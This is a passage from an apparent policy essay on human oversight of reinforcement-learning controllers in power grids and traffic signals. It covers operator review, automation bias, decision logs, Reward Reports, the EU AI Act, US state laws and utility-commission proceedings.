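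Three of the eight then used the tool freely and rated it. Usability scored 92 out of 100, and workload scored zero, the best possible result. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent performance on the tasks, so the whole group might have rated it less favorably. The operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows which switches to change, because they already knew. Skipping it saves time when the shortlist is familiar, but would be dangerous with a policy that proposes new layouts.

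The study reports neither an acceptance rate nor a count of errors caught, because it included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice. An acceptance rate alone would not have revealed much. Suppose two control rooms each receive 100 recommendations, 5 of them harmful, and each accepts 95. The first room rejects the 5 harmful ones, while the second rejects 5 good ones and carries out all the harmful ones.

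To tell the two apart, a utility would have to plant faulty recommendations in a training simulator and count how many its operators reject. If eight operators each saw 12 faulty recommendations, the utility could estimate the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points. The estimate would be less precise if some operators were much better at catching them than others.

### A contest winner as an adviser

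Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, adapted an RL system to advise operators. The system had won the 2022 Learning to Run a Power Network contest, in which it acted alone. All their results come from a simulated grid with 118 substations, and the study had no operators as subjects.

For planning the next day, the system has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly it favors switching over redispatch. The researchers ran the system on about 245 congested days.

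| Preference for switching | Congestion left, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with the switching-only plan | Redispatch, compared with the redispatch-only plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

An operator can compare several plans for the same day. The plan at 0.75 requires about 50% more switching than the plan at 0.5 but reduces redispatch by more than 80%. During live operation, the system responds to an expected overload with a ranked list of actions in under three seconds. The operator tests these actions in a simulation and confirms one.

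The researchers also tested how switching-only plans made for one forecast performed when the forecast was wrong, with 10% more wind power, with 10% less, and with 25% more on one side of the grid and 25% less on the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few made the overloads far worse.

An operator who checked such a plan against the original forecast the policy used would see a reassuring result and probably approve the plan. Catching the fault requires testing the plan against other forecasts. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering building that check into their assistant.

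### Attention and skill

AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing AI assistance for electricity, rail and air traffic control. Its partners include TenneT and the French grid operator RTE. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for people and AI to share the work. In the first, the AI advises and a person carries out every action, as with GridOptions. In the second, the person and the AI can both act and learn from each other. In the third, the AI runs whole functions by itself, and the operator steps in when something fails.

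The project has published more about how it will test operators than about how they perform. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring trust and workload, but gives no results from operators. Bessa (2026) wrote in *AINETUS* in February that the components were due to be put together on a virtual machine at RTE in April.

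One of those components is meant to predict when an RL policy is about to fail, so that the operator can take over in time. Predicting failure is hard. In the contests held up to 2021, the best policies failed in more than 30% of test scenarios, and according to Viebahn and colleagues' 2022 paper, alarms based on the policies' confidence were only about as successful as the policies themselves.

Operators may also stop looking for failures. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it properly. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that automation bias can occur even when a person has the formal authority to decide. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which human oversight often became a formality, and evidence that AI can improve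 people's work in areas they know well while causing more failures near the limits of their expertise.

Much of this research concerns risk assessment and other professional decisions, so it doesn't establish how strong the bias would be in a control room. But a substation layout that no operator has used before is near the limit of anyone's expertise, and the operator's check matters most for such layouts.

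Some designs are meant to keep operators thinking. GridOptions presents several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, instead of one plan to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, and alerting them when the tool recommends something new. A utility could also require operators to write down a plan before they see the recommendation, though that would take time they may not have in an emergency.

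Loss of skill is a longer-term risk, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues also name. If an autonomous system fails twice a year and a utility has five teams of operators, each team would handle a real failure about once every two and a half years and would need regular simulator practice to stay good at it. For now, operators may be getting more practice. Using interviews and questionnaires about control-room work, Svensson found that more volatile grids have shifted operators' tasks from monitoring toward action.

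### Reconstructing a decision

Operators can learn from a bad recommendation, and answer for it, only if they can find out what happened. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgment, not a survey result, and the article describes AI used for demand forecasting and maintenance planning, not for control of the grid.

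Reconstructing what a learned controller read and did should be fairly easy if the utility plans for it. A trained policy that doesn't change or act at random always gives the same output for the same input, so the utility needs to store the input, the version of the policy, its output, any change a guard made, and the operator's response. Storage is cheap. The speed-limit policy on I-24 in Tennessee made about 70 million decisions in its first year. At 50 bytes each, enough for the few numbers it uses, a full record would take 3.5 gigabytes.

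Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini write in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that operators cannot currently make sense of RL policies' decisions. They plan to develop counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the input that would have changed the action. For example, an operator might learn that the policy would have left a substation alone if a certain line had been at 92% of its limit instead of 97%. These explanations can only refer to the policy's inputs, so they cannot reveal that the policy neglects a neighborhood if no input describes the neighborhoods a line serves.

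Many utilities may not yet have a full list of the AI they use. In September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of AI in gas, water and electric utilities, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The companies have 60 days to describe every use and must disclose their procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. An inventory would show where AI influences decisions, but reconstructing a particular decision would still require a log.

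### Decisions too fast to review

On I-24, the policy makes about 190,000 decisions a day. Reviewing each one for 10 seconds would take more than 500 hours a day, or 67 people working eight-hour shifts. Human review would be similarly impractical in a city with thousands of traffic signals that each act every few seconds, or for a voltage controller that adjusts equipment continuously, so automatic guards have to do the immediate checking.

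People can still approve the guards, switch the controller off, and review a sample of its decisions afterwards. If a reviewer on I-24 looked at 200 random decisions a day, a fault that affected 1 decision in 1,000 would appear in the sample about once every five days. The reviewer would still have to recognize the fault, and drivers would already have passed the sign.

Changes to a grid's layout usually leave more time. According to Fuxjäger and colleagues, operators have between a few minutes and several hours to relieve an overload, so a recommendation that arrives within three seconds leaves nearly all of that time for review. But operators rarely have both plenty of time and good information. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions at TenneT's control room in which operators described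 their reasoning aloud. When planning a day ahead, operators have time to compare plans but must rely on uncertain forecasts, while during an outage they know the problem but have to act immediately.

For an unplanned outage, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator first limit the AI's search for a solution, for instance to one region and less than five minutes of computing. The AI then returns a few options, and the operator picks one. This keeps the operator in charge of the search, but the AI won't find a better solution outside the chosen region. The researchers have not yet shown how often operators would choose well under the pressure of an outage.

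### What operators can and cannot see

Operators are best at catching failures that appear as a physical problem during their shift. They would notice a plan that overloads a line or depends on a switch they can't operate remotely. They can also run checks that an optimizer leaves out. The German research project *InnOpTEM* found that operators would still have to check its proposed layouts extensively for faults inside substations, short-circuit currents, and power shifted into lower-voltage grids, much like traffic pushed from a highway onto local streets.

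Unequal service is much harder to see from a control room. TenneT's operators count serving customers among their goals, but none of the five quantities that GridOptions minimizes shows which customers a plan puts at risk. During the Texas blackouts, the utilities chose which circuits to turn off, so an operator at ERCOT could have handled the emergency correctly without knowing which neighborhoods had lost power.

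Even an operator who sees the neighborhoods may not notice the pattern. Suppose a utility has to disconnect customers ten times in a year, and the same district loses power seven of those times. If five teams of operators each handle two of the shortages, a typical team sees the district lose power once or twice, which looks like bad luck. Somebody would have to add up the year's records to notice the problem.

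Traffic staff can overlook the same problems as the controller they supervise, as happened with older systems that didn't learn. Minnesota's engineers discounted waits on the ramps, and Omaha's staff seldom saw a need to intervene even though their system was lengthening most trips. A person watching a learned signal controller would be just as likely to miss pedestrians whom the sensors don't count, unless cameras or visits to the street showed them waiting.

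Utilities could add to the screen where operators compare plans the number of hours each district has been without power over the past year. An operator might then prefer a plan that spares the district with the worst record, but would need permission to choose that plan even if it costs more.

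## Audits, public records and law

A power operator who wants to spare the district with the worst outage record, at extra cost, needs permission from someone outside the control room, and so does a traffic engineer who wants to give more weight to waiting times on side streets. Managers, regulators and legislators can grant that permission or order the change themselves, but first they have to know what the controller is maximizing.

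### Writing the objective down

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for describing a reinforcement learning system. It first lists the system's owner, dates and a contact. It then states the goal, the quantities in the reward, known ways of exploiting the reward, and "oversight metrics", which somebody monitors but which don't count toward the reward. Later sections cover the people and agencies affected, how they can contest a decision, and how engineers built and tested the system. The report ends with a schedule for revisiting it, events that force an earlier review, and a changelog. The changelog is the main novelty, because older documents such as model cards describe a trained model at one point in time.

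Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) write in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the primary risks of ordinary machine learning are in a model's outputs, while those of RL come from the specification, meaning what the controller observes, what it can do, what earns reward and how far ahead it looks. The case for a reward report rests on this claim, because an inspector who waits to see the controller's behavior arrives after the important decisions have been made.

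Much of the evidence so far suggests that reading a controller's specification can reveal faults in its objective. In one hypothetical case, a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 left a driver at a red light indefinitely, which anyone could have worked out from the specification. But Pan and colleagues found rewards that did no damage with a small neural network and failed with a larger one, and rewarding average speed worked well at a junction in Manchester but terribly in Ingolstadt. Nobody could have predicted those results from the formula alone, so a report also needs test results for the exact policy that will run.

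The policy paper names three audiences: trade regulators, agencies that set standards for a field such as transportation, and civil society groups. Gilbert and colleagues also expect courts to use the reports as "design receipts". A plaintiff claiming negligence usually has to show that the designer could have foreseen the harm, and a report that lists the harm as a known failure mode would help prove it. Gilbert and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also gives an agency's lawyers a reason to keep the list of failure modes short, unless the law requires the list or protects agencies that write an honest one.

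### A fictional freeway exit

The template comes with a traffic example, which is invented. Caltrans, California's transportation department, runs a controller that advises automated cars near an exit from State Route 24 in Oakland. Its reward is

$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - 0.1 \sum_i \max[1 - h_i(t),\, 0],$$

where $v(t)$ is the overall speed of traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 meters per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle ahead.

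Because the formula and its constants are published, readers can check what the controller is rewarded for. A car that follows half a second behind another lowers the reward by 0.05 points, which the controller can recover by raising the speed of traffic by 0.05 meters per second. Tailgating therefore carries little penalty unless it causes a collision, which ends the simulated run and all further reward.

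Caltrans meets officials from Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. On April 1 it tells them that the controller treats diesel vehicles near the exit differently. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but do not change the reward, because accidents have not increased and drivers have not complained. On May 15 they note that significantly fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, and again change nothing. On June 12 the cities call an emergency meeting because residents near Emeryville are complaining about trucks on their streets. A task force then has up to two more regular meetings, or about 12 weeks, to recommend a fix.

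In this story, monitoring found the problem 72 days before complaints made anyone act. The fictional report lists a shift in the oversight metrics as grounds for a review, but it lets Caltrans decide whether to hold one and sets no threshold in advance. A threshold for diesel traffic could have forced the review in May.

### An entry for one signal

A report for the junction in the theory section, with a busy main road and a quiet side street, might contain the following.

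| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | City signals office; name of the vendor; version of the policy in service |
| Goal | Low total delay, with nobody waiting more than two minutes |
| Reward, every 5 seconds | Minus the number of stopped vehicles; discount factor 0.99 |
| Left out of the reward | Pedestrians, vehicles the detectors miss, queues on other streets |
| Guards | Minimum green for people crossing; forced green or walk signal after 120 seconds of red |
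| Oversight metrics | Average and longest waits on the side street, main road and crosswalk, from a separate camera |
| Known failure modes | Leaves a lone car at red; neglects the side street when its detector breaks |
| Who can demand a review | The pedestrian advisory board, any council member, or 25 residents |
| Automatic triggers | Retraining; a detector out for 24 hours; an average crosswalk wait above 50 seconds for a week |
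| Changelog | Version 1.1: discount factor raised from 0.9 after a test left a side-street car waiting indefinitely |

The row on what the reward omits is probably the most useful to residents and the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. The automatic triggers would work even if nobody complained.

A report is also of little use once the city has replaced the policy it describes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to large AI models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in service was the one it had tested. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies be required to disclose a change in capability, in measured behavior or in a component of the system. A city could check its policy more easily, because it can require its vendor to hand over every version and record which one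 each signal runs. The I-24 speed limits show the need for such records, because public documents conflict on whether the policy that sets them still learns.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a shorter "policy card", which states what a policy was trained on, where it is valid, what it optimizes, which limits it stays within and how it should fail safely. On the book's maturity scale, a system needs a card, a safety filter and logs from running in the background before it controls anything.

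No public agency appears to have used a Reward Report, and the project's website, Reward Reports, lists none. Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course* that the public has to document these systems because the companies that run many of them are largely unregulated, and asks volunteers to help write reports. Volunteers would struggle to describe a city's traffic signals without the city's help, though they can describe a film recommender from published papers.

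### Records that agencies already publish

The Netherlands comes closer to having a working public record. Its national Algorithm Register includes South Holland's "intelligent" traffic signals, which respond to live data. The province lists them as a high-risk AI system, reports a privacy impact assessment, and gives one address for questions and another for formal objections. According to another entry, a separate safety algorithm can interrupt the one that controls the lights, and vehicles send the signals anonymized position and priority messages. The signals are not known to use RL, so these entries are evidence only about record-keeping.

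North Brabant describes the same type of signal in its Algorithm Register entry, *intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, but files it under "other algorithms" and leaves the impact assessment blank. Participation in the register is voluntary, and most municipalities publish no risky algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*.

In 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned the transport minister that traffic signals might be processing personal data. It wrote again in March 2024, in *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens*, because it had found one municipality using the signals carelessly, with open questions about whether the municipality needed to process personal data. CROW's *Verslag gesprek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens en IenW*, the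 minutes of a meeting between the regulator and the ministry, describes a municipality that could not properly answer the regulator's basic privacy questions. The regulator could intervene because the signals might process personal data, but privacy law gives it no similar reason to ask how long pedestrians wait.

San José, California, publishes its reviews of AI systems, including one that turns lights green for buses. The city says the system uses supervised learning, so it predicts from labeled examples and is not RL. The review form lists the responsible department and the system's aims of faster buses, less congestion and less pollution. In February 2026 the city extended the system to every bus route and reported a 20% increase in bus speeds (Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI*, 2026). A Reward Report would also need an oversight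 metric for the people on the cross street, who wait while the bus goes through.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation for high-risk AI systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include any AI system intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

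Whether a learned controller counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on how "safety component" is read. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. On that reading, a guard that blocks conflicting green lights would count, while the policy that decides who waits might not. Article 3's broader definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover the policy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) cautions that not every AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk. The two Dutch provinces have already labeled the same type of signal differently.

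Even a controller that does qualify escapes the provisions most useful to the public. In the 2024 text:

| Provision | Most other high-risk uses in Annex III | Road traffic, water and energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and providers of public services assess the effects on fundamental rights before use | Exempt |
| Article 49 | Registration in an EU database | Registration at national level |
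| Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation | Exempt |

The Article 27 exemption probably harms the public most. Without it, a city would have to write down which groups the system was likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and what the city would do if the harm occurred. A Reward Report's section on stakeholders covers similar questions, and a city can still answer them voluntarily. The Act does not require the national registers to be open to the public.

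The exemption from Article 86 matters less for traffic signals than for power supply. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and a long red light would rarely qualify. A household that loses power for two days because software selected its circuit for disconnection would have a better claim, but the exemption removes it.

Suppliers must still manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Agencies that use the systems must keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 85, anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. But a resident would need evidence of a violation, and giving a neighborhood three-minute waits is not in itself one.

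The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start for systems listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law has until August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 27 and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Articles 49 and 86 are outside those sections but depend on that classification, so in practice they are presumably delayed too.

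### American rules

The Montana Legislature's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires whoever deploys AI that controls a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized framework. *2-10-203. Definitions* limits "artificial intelligence system" to systems based on machine learning, so the law could cover an RL pump controller but not one that follows rules written by engineers.

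The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The section does not require anyone to publish the policy, send it to a regulator or test it. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) was stronger. It required operators to review and test the policy every year, to have a way of running the facility without AI, and to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* recounts that legislators removed this last duty before passage. The duty would have helped with evaluation as well as emergencies, because an agency that can safely switch a controller off can measure its effects, as Minnesota did with its ramp meters.

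Federal rules on AI mostly govern the federal government's own systems. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, seek public feedback and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. These duties would suit a city's traffic signal controller well, but the memorandum does not bind cities, states or private utilities.

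The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. These require certified human operators and hold grid companies responsible for reliability, whatever software the companies use. The emergency standard requires companies to plan disconnections to avoid cutting off loads the grid depends on, such as facilities that supply gas to power plants. It does not require them to share outages evenly between neighborhoods, so a policy could meet the standard while disconnecting the same district every time.

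Civil rights law used to give residents a more direct way to challenge unequal effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, as many city transportation departments do. Federal agencies' regulations extended the ban to disparate impact, meaning unequal effects even without proof of intent. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations, so residents have had to rely on federal agencies to enforce them.

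In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations. The repeal did not cover the Transportation Department's separate regulation, but under the order, residents who documented longer red lights in Black neighborhoods could expect little help from federal agencies. They could still allege intentional discrimination, but that would be hard to prove against a learned policy if its designers never considered race and the gap came from missing detectors.

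### How a utility commission hears from customers

State commissions regulate investor-owned electric, gas and water companies in the United States, and for about a century they have partly filled the role of user feedback. A company that wants to raise its rates must file a public case. Other parties can join, including, in many states, an office that represents consumers. They send the company written questions, which it must answer, and cross-examine its experts. The commission can then reject the request or attach conditions.

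In a regulatory proceeding, a consumer advocate can investigate on behalf of all customers, even if none of them has noticed a problem. If a utility wanted to let a learned policy choose which circuits to disconnect, the advocate could ask for the reward function and for each district's hours without power. The advocate could also challenge the list of protected circuits in time to change it before the next shortage.

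In the audit of utilities' AI described earlier, New York's utility regulators are already using their power to compel disclosure. The state's audits can do more than produce an inventory, which changes nothing by itself, because they can lead to orders. Hoodline (2026) reports that after a different audit, National Grid planned to submit schedules for carrying out the audit's recommendations, and that the commission can demand revisions or extra reports.

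Regulators do not always monitor the conditions they impose on utilities. An older audit by the state comptroller, reported by Newsday, found that the commission's staff had failed to do so properly. Some orders were ambiguous and lacked short-term performance measures or consequences for noncompliance. An order to "ensure fair outcomes" from a learned controller would also be ambiguous, but regulators could at least check compliance with a limit on the difference in outage hours between districts.

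The usual reliability figures can also hide unequal service. Commissions commonly track the average time a customer goes without power each year. If 1,000 of a utility's 100,000 customers lose power for 50 hours each and nobody else loses any, the average is only 30 minutes. Somebody therefore has to compare neighborhoods to find the difference. The advocate may overlook it too, because the advocate represents consumers as a whole, and most of them benefit from lower bills.

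State utility commissions leave a large gap in the oversight of water systems. Most Americans get their water from publicly owned utilities, which the commissions usually do not regulate, on the theory that voters can hold local officials responsible.

### What cities could borrow

A city department usually runs traffic signals and answers to the mayor and council, not to an outside commission. Elections give voters little say over signal timing, because one vote every few years also has to cover schools, policing, taxes and everything else the city does.

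Required disclosure would be the easiest part to copy, because a city is the vendor's customer and can make the vendor disclose the reward function, test results and every new version as a condition of the contract. The city has the most bargaining power before it signs. Once the city has these records, state public-records laws may give residents access to them, subject to exemptions.

Public proceedings would also be fairly easy to adapt to learned controllers. A council committee could hold a hearing before the city adopts a reward or changes what it counts, such as whether it includes pedestrians. A small adjustment to the learning rate would not need a hearing. Hearings would work better if residents chose between specific waiting times instead of commenting on a formula.

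Many city councils already have the power to order changes, as Seattle's showed with its budget condition, but they seldom use it for traffic signals. Permanent rules could make the process less dependent on a campaign, for example by letting an advisory board require the department to complete a review within 60 days.

A funded advocate would be the hardest to reproduce because utility customers can pay for one through their bills, but road users aren't billed for traffic lights. The city could set aside part of the project's budget. Seattle's mayor once proposed spending $6.8 million on traffic technology in a single year, and 1% of that, $68,000, might pay for a part-time analyst. Several small cities could share an advocate, or a state could create an office for all of them.

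### Objections

Small agencies will object to the cost, though the paperwork need not be expensive. If a first report takes 40 hours and eight reviews take 6 hours each, the total is 88 hours for the year, or less than half an hour per signal for a policy that runs 200 similar signals. Collecting independent data on thousands of waits would cost considerably more. A small town might reasonably keep its timers until it can afford to measure how a replacement performs, or set a simple limit on how long lights stay red and check that it is met.

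Review could also be too slow for software. A rate case often takes most of a year, and the I-24 system had been through 16 releases by the end of 2024. Public bodies are slow to act on audits, too. In April 2025 New York's comptroller found that state agencies, including the transportation department, were using AI without enough guidance, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). By 2026 New York City had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

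A regulator could approve limits on the policy instead of each version of it. Engineers could then retrain the policy as long as they kept the same reward terms, maximum wait and thresholds for review. An advocate could compare versions during a background run, like the month-long ones on I-24, without delaying the release.

Regulatory capture is harder to guard against. Regulators may depend on the vendor to explain its system, and engineers may move between jobs at the regulator and the vendor. Cameras separate from the vendor's and an advocate with an independent budget would help, since neither relies on the vendor's account. But if the same vendor supplies the controller, the sensors and the evaluation, a public hearing may only give its figures official approval.

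Vendors will say that disclosure would give away trade secrets, and some of what they protect, such as the training method or the neural network's weights, may be valuable. Utility commissions routinely let parties examine confidential material under orders not to share it. The public needs much less information. The I-24 policy's whole reward function is already public, and competitors would learn little from a statement that a signal controller ignores pedestrians. Publishing a list of the circuits a utility protects from disconnection is a more serious concern, because an attacker could use it. The utility could give the full list to the regulator and the advocate, and publish only the share of each district's homes on protected circuits.
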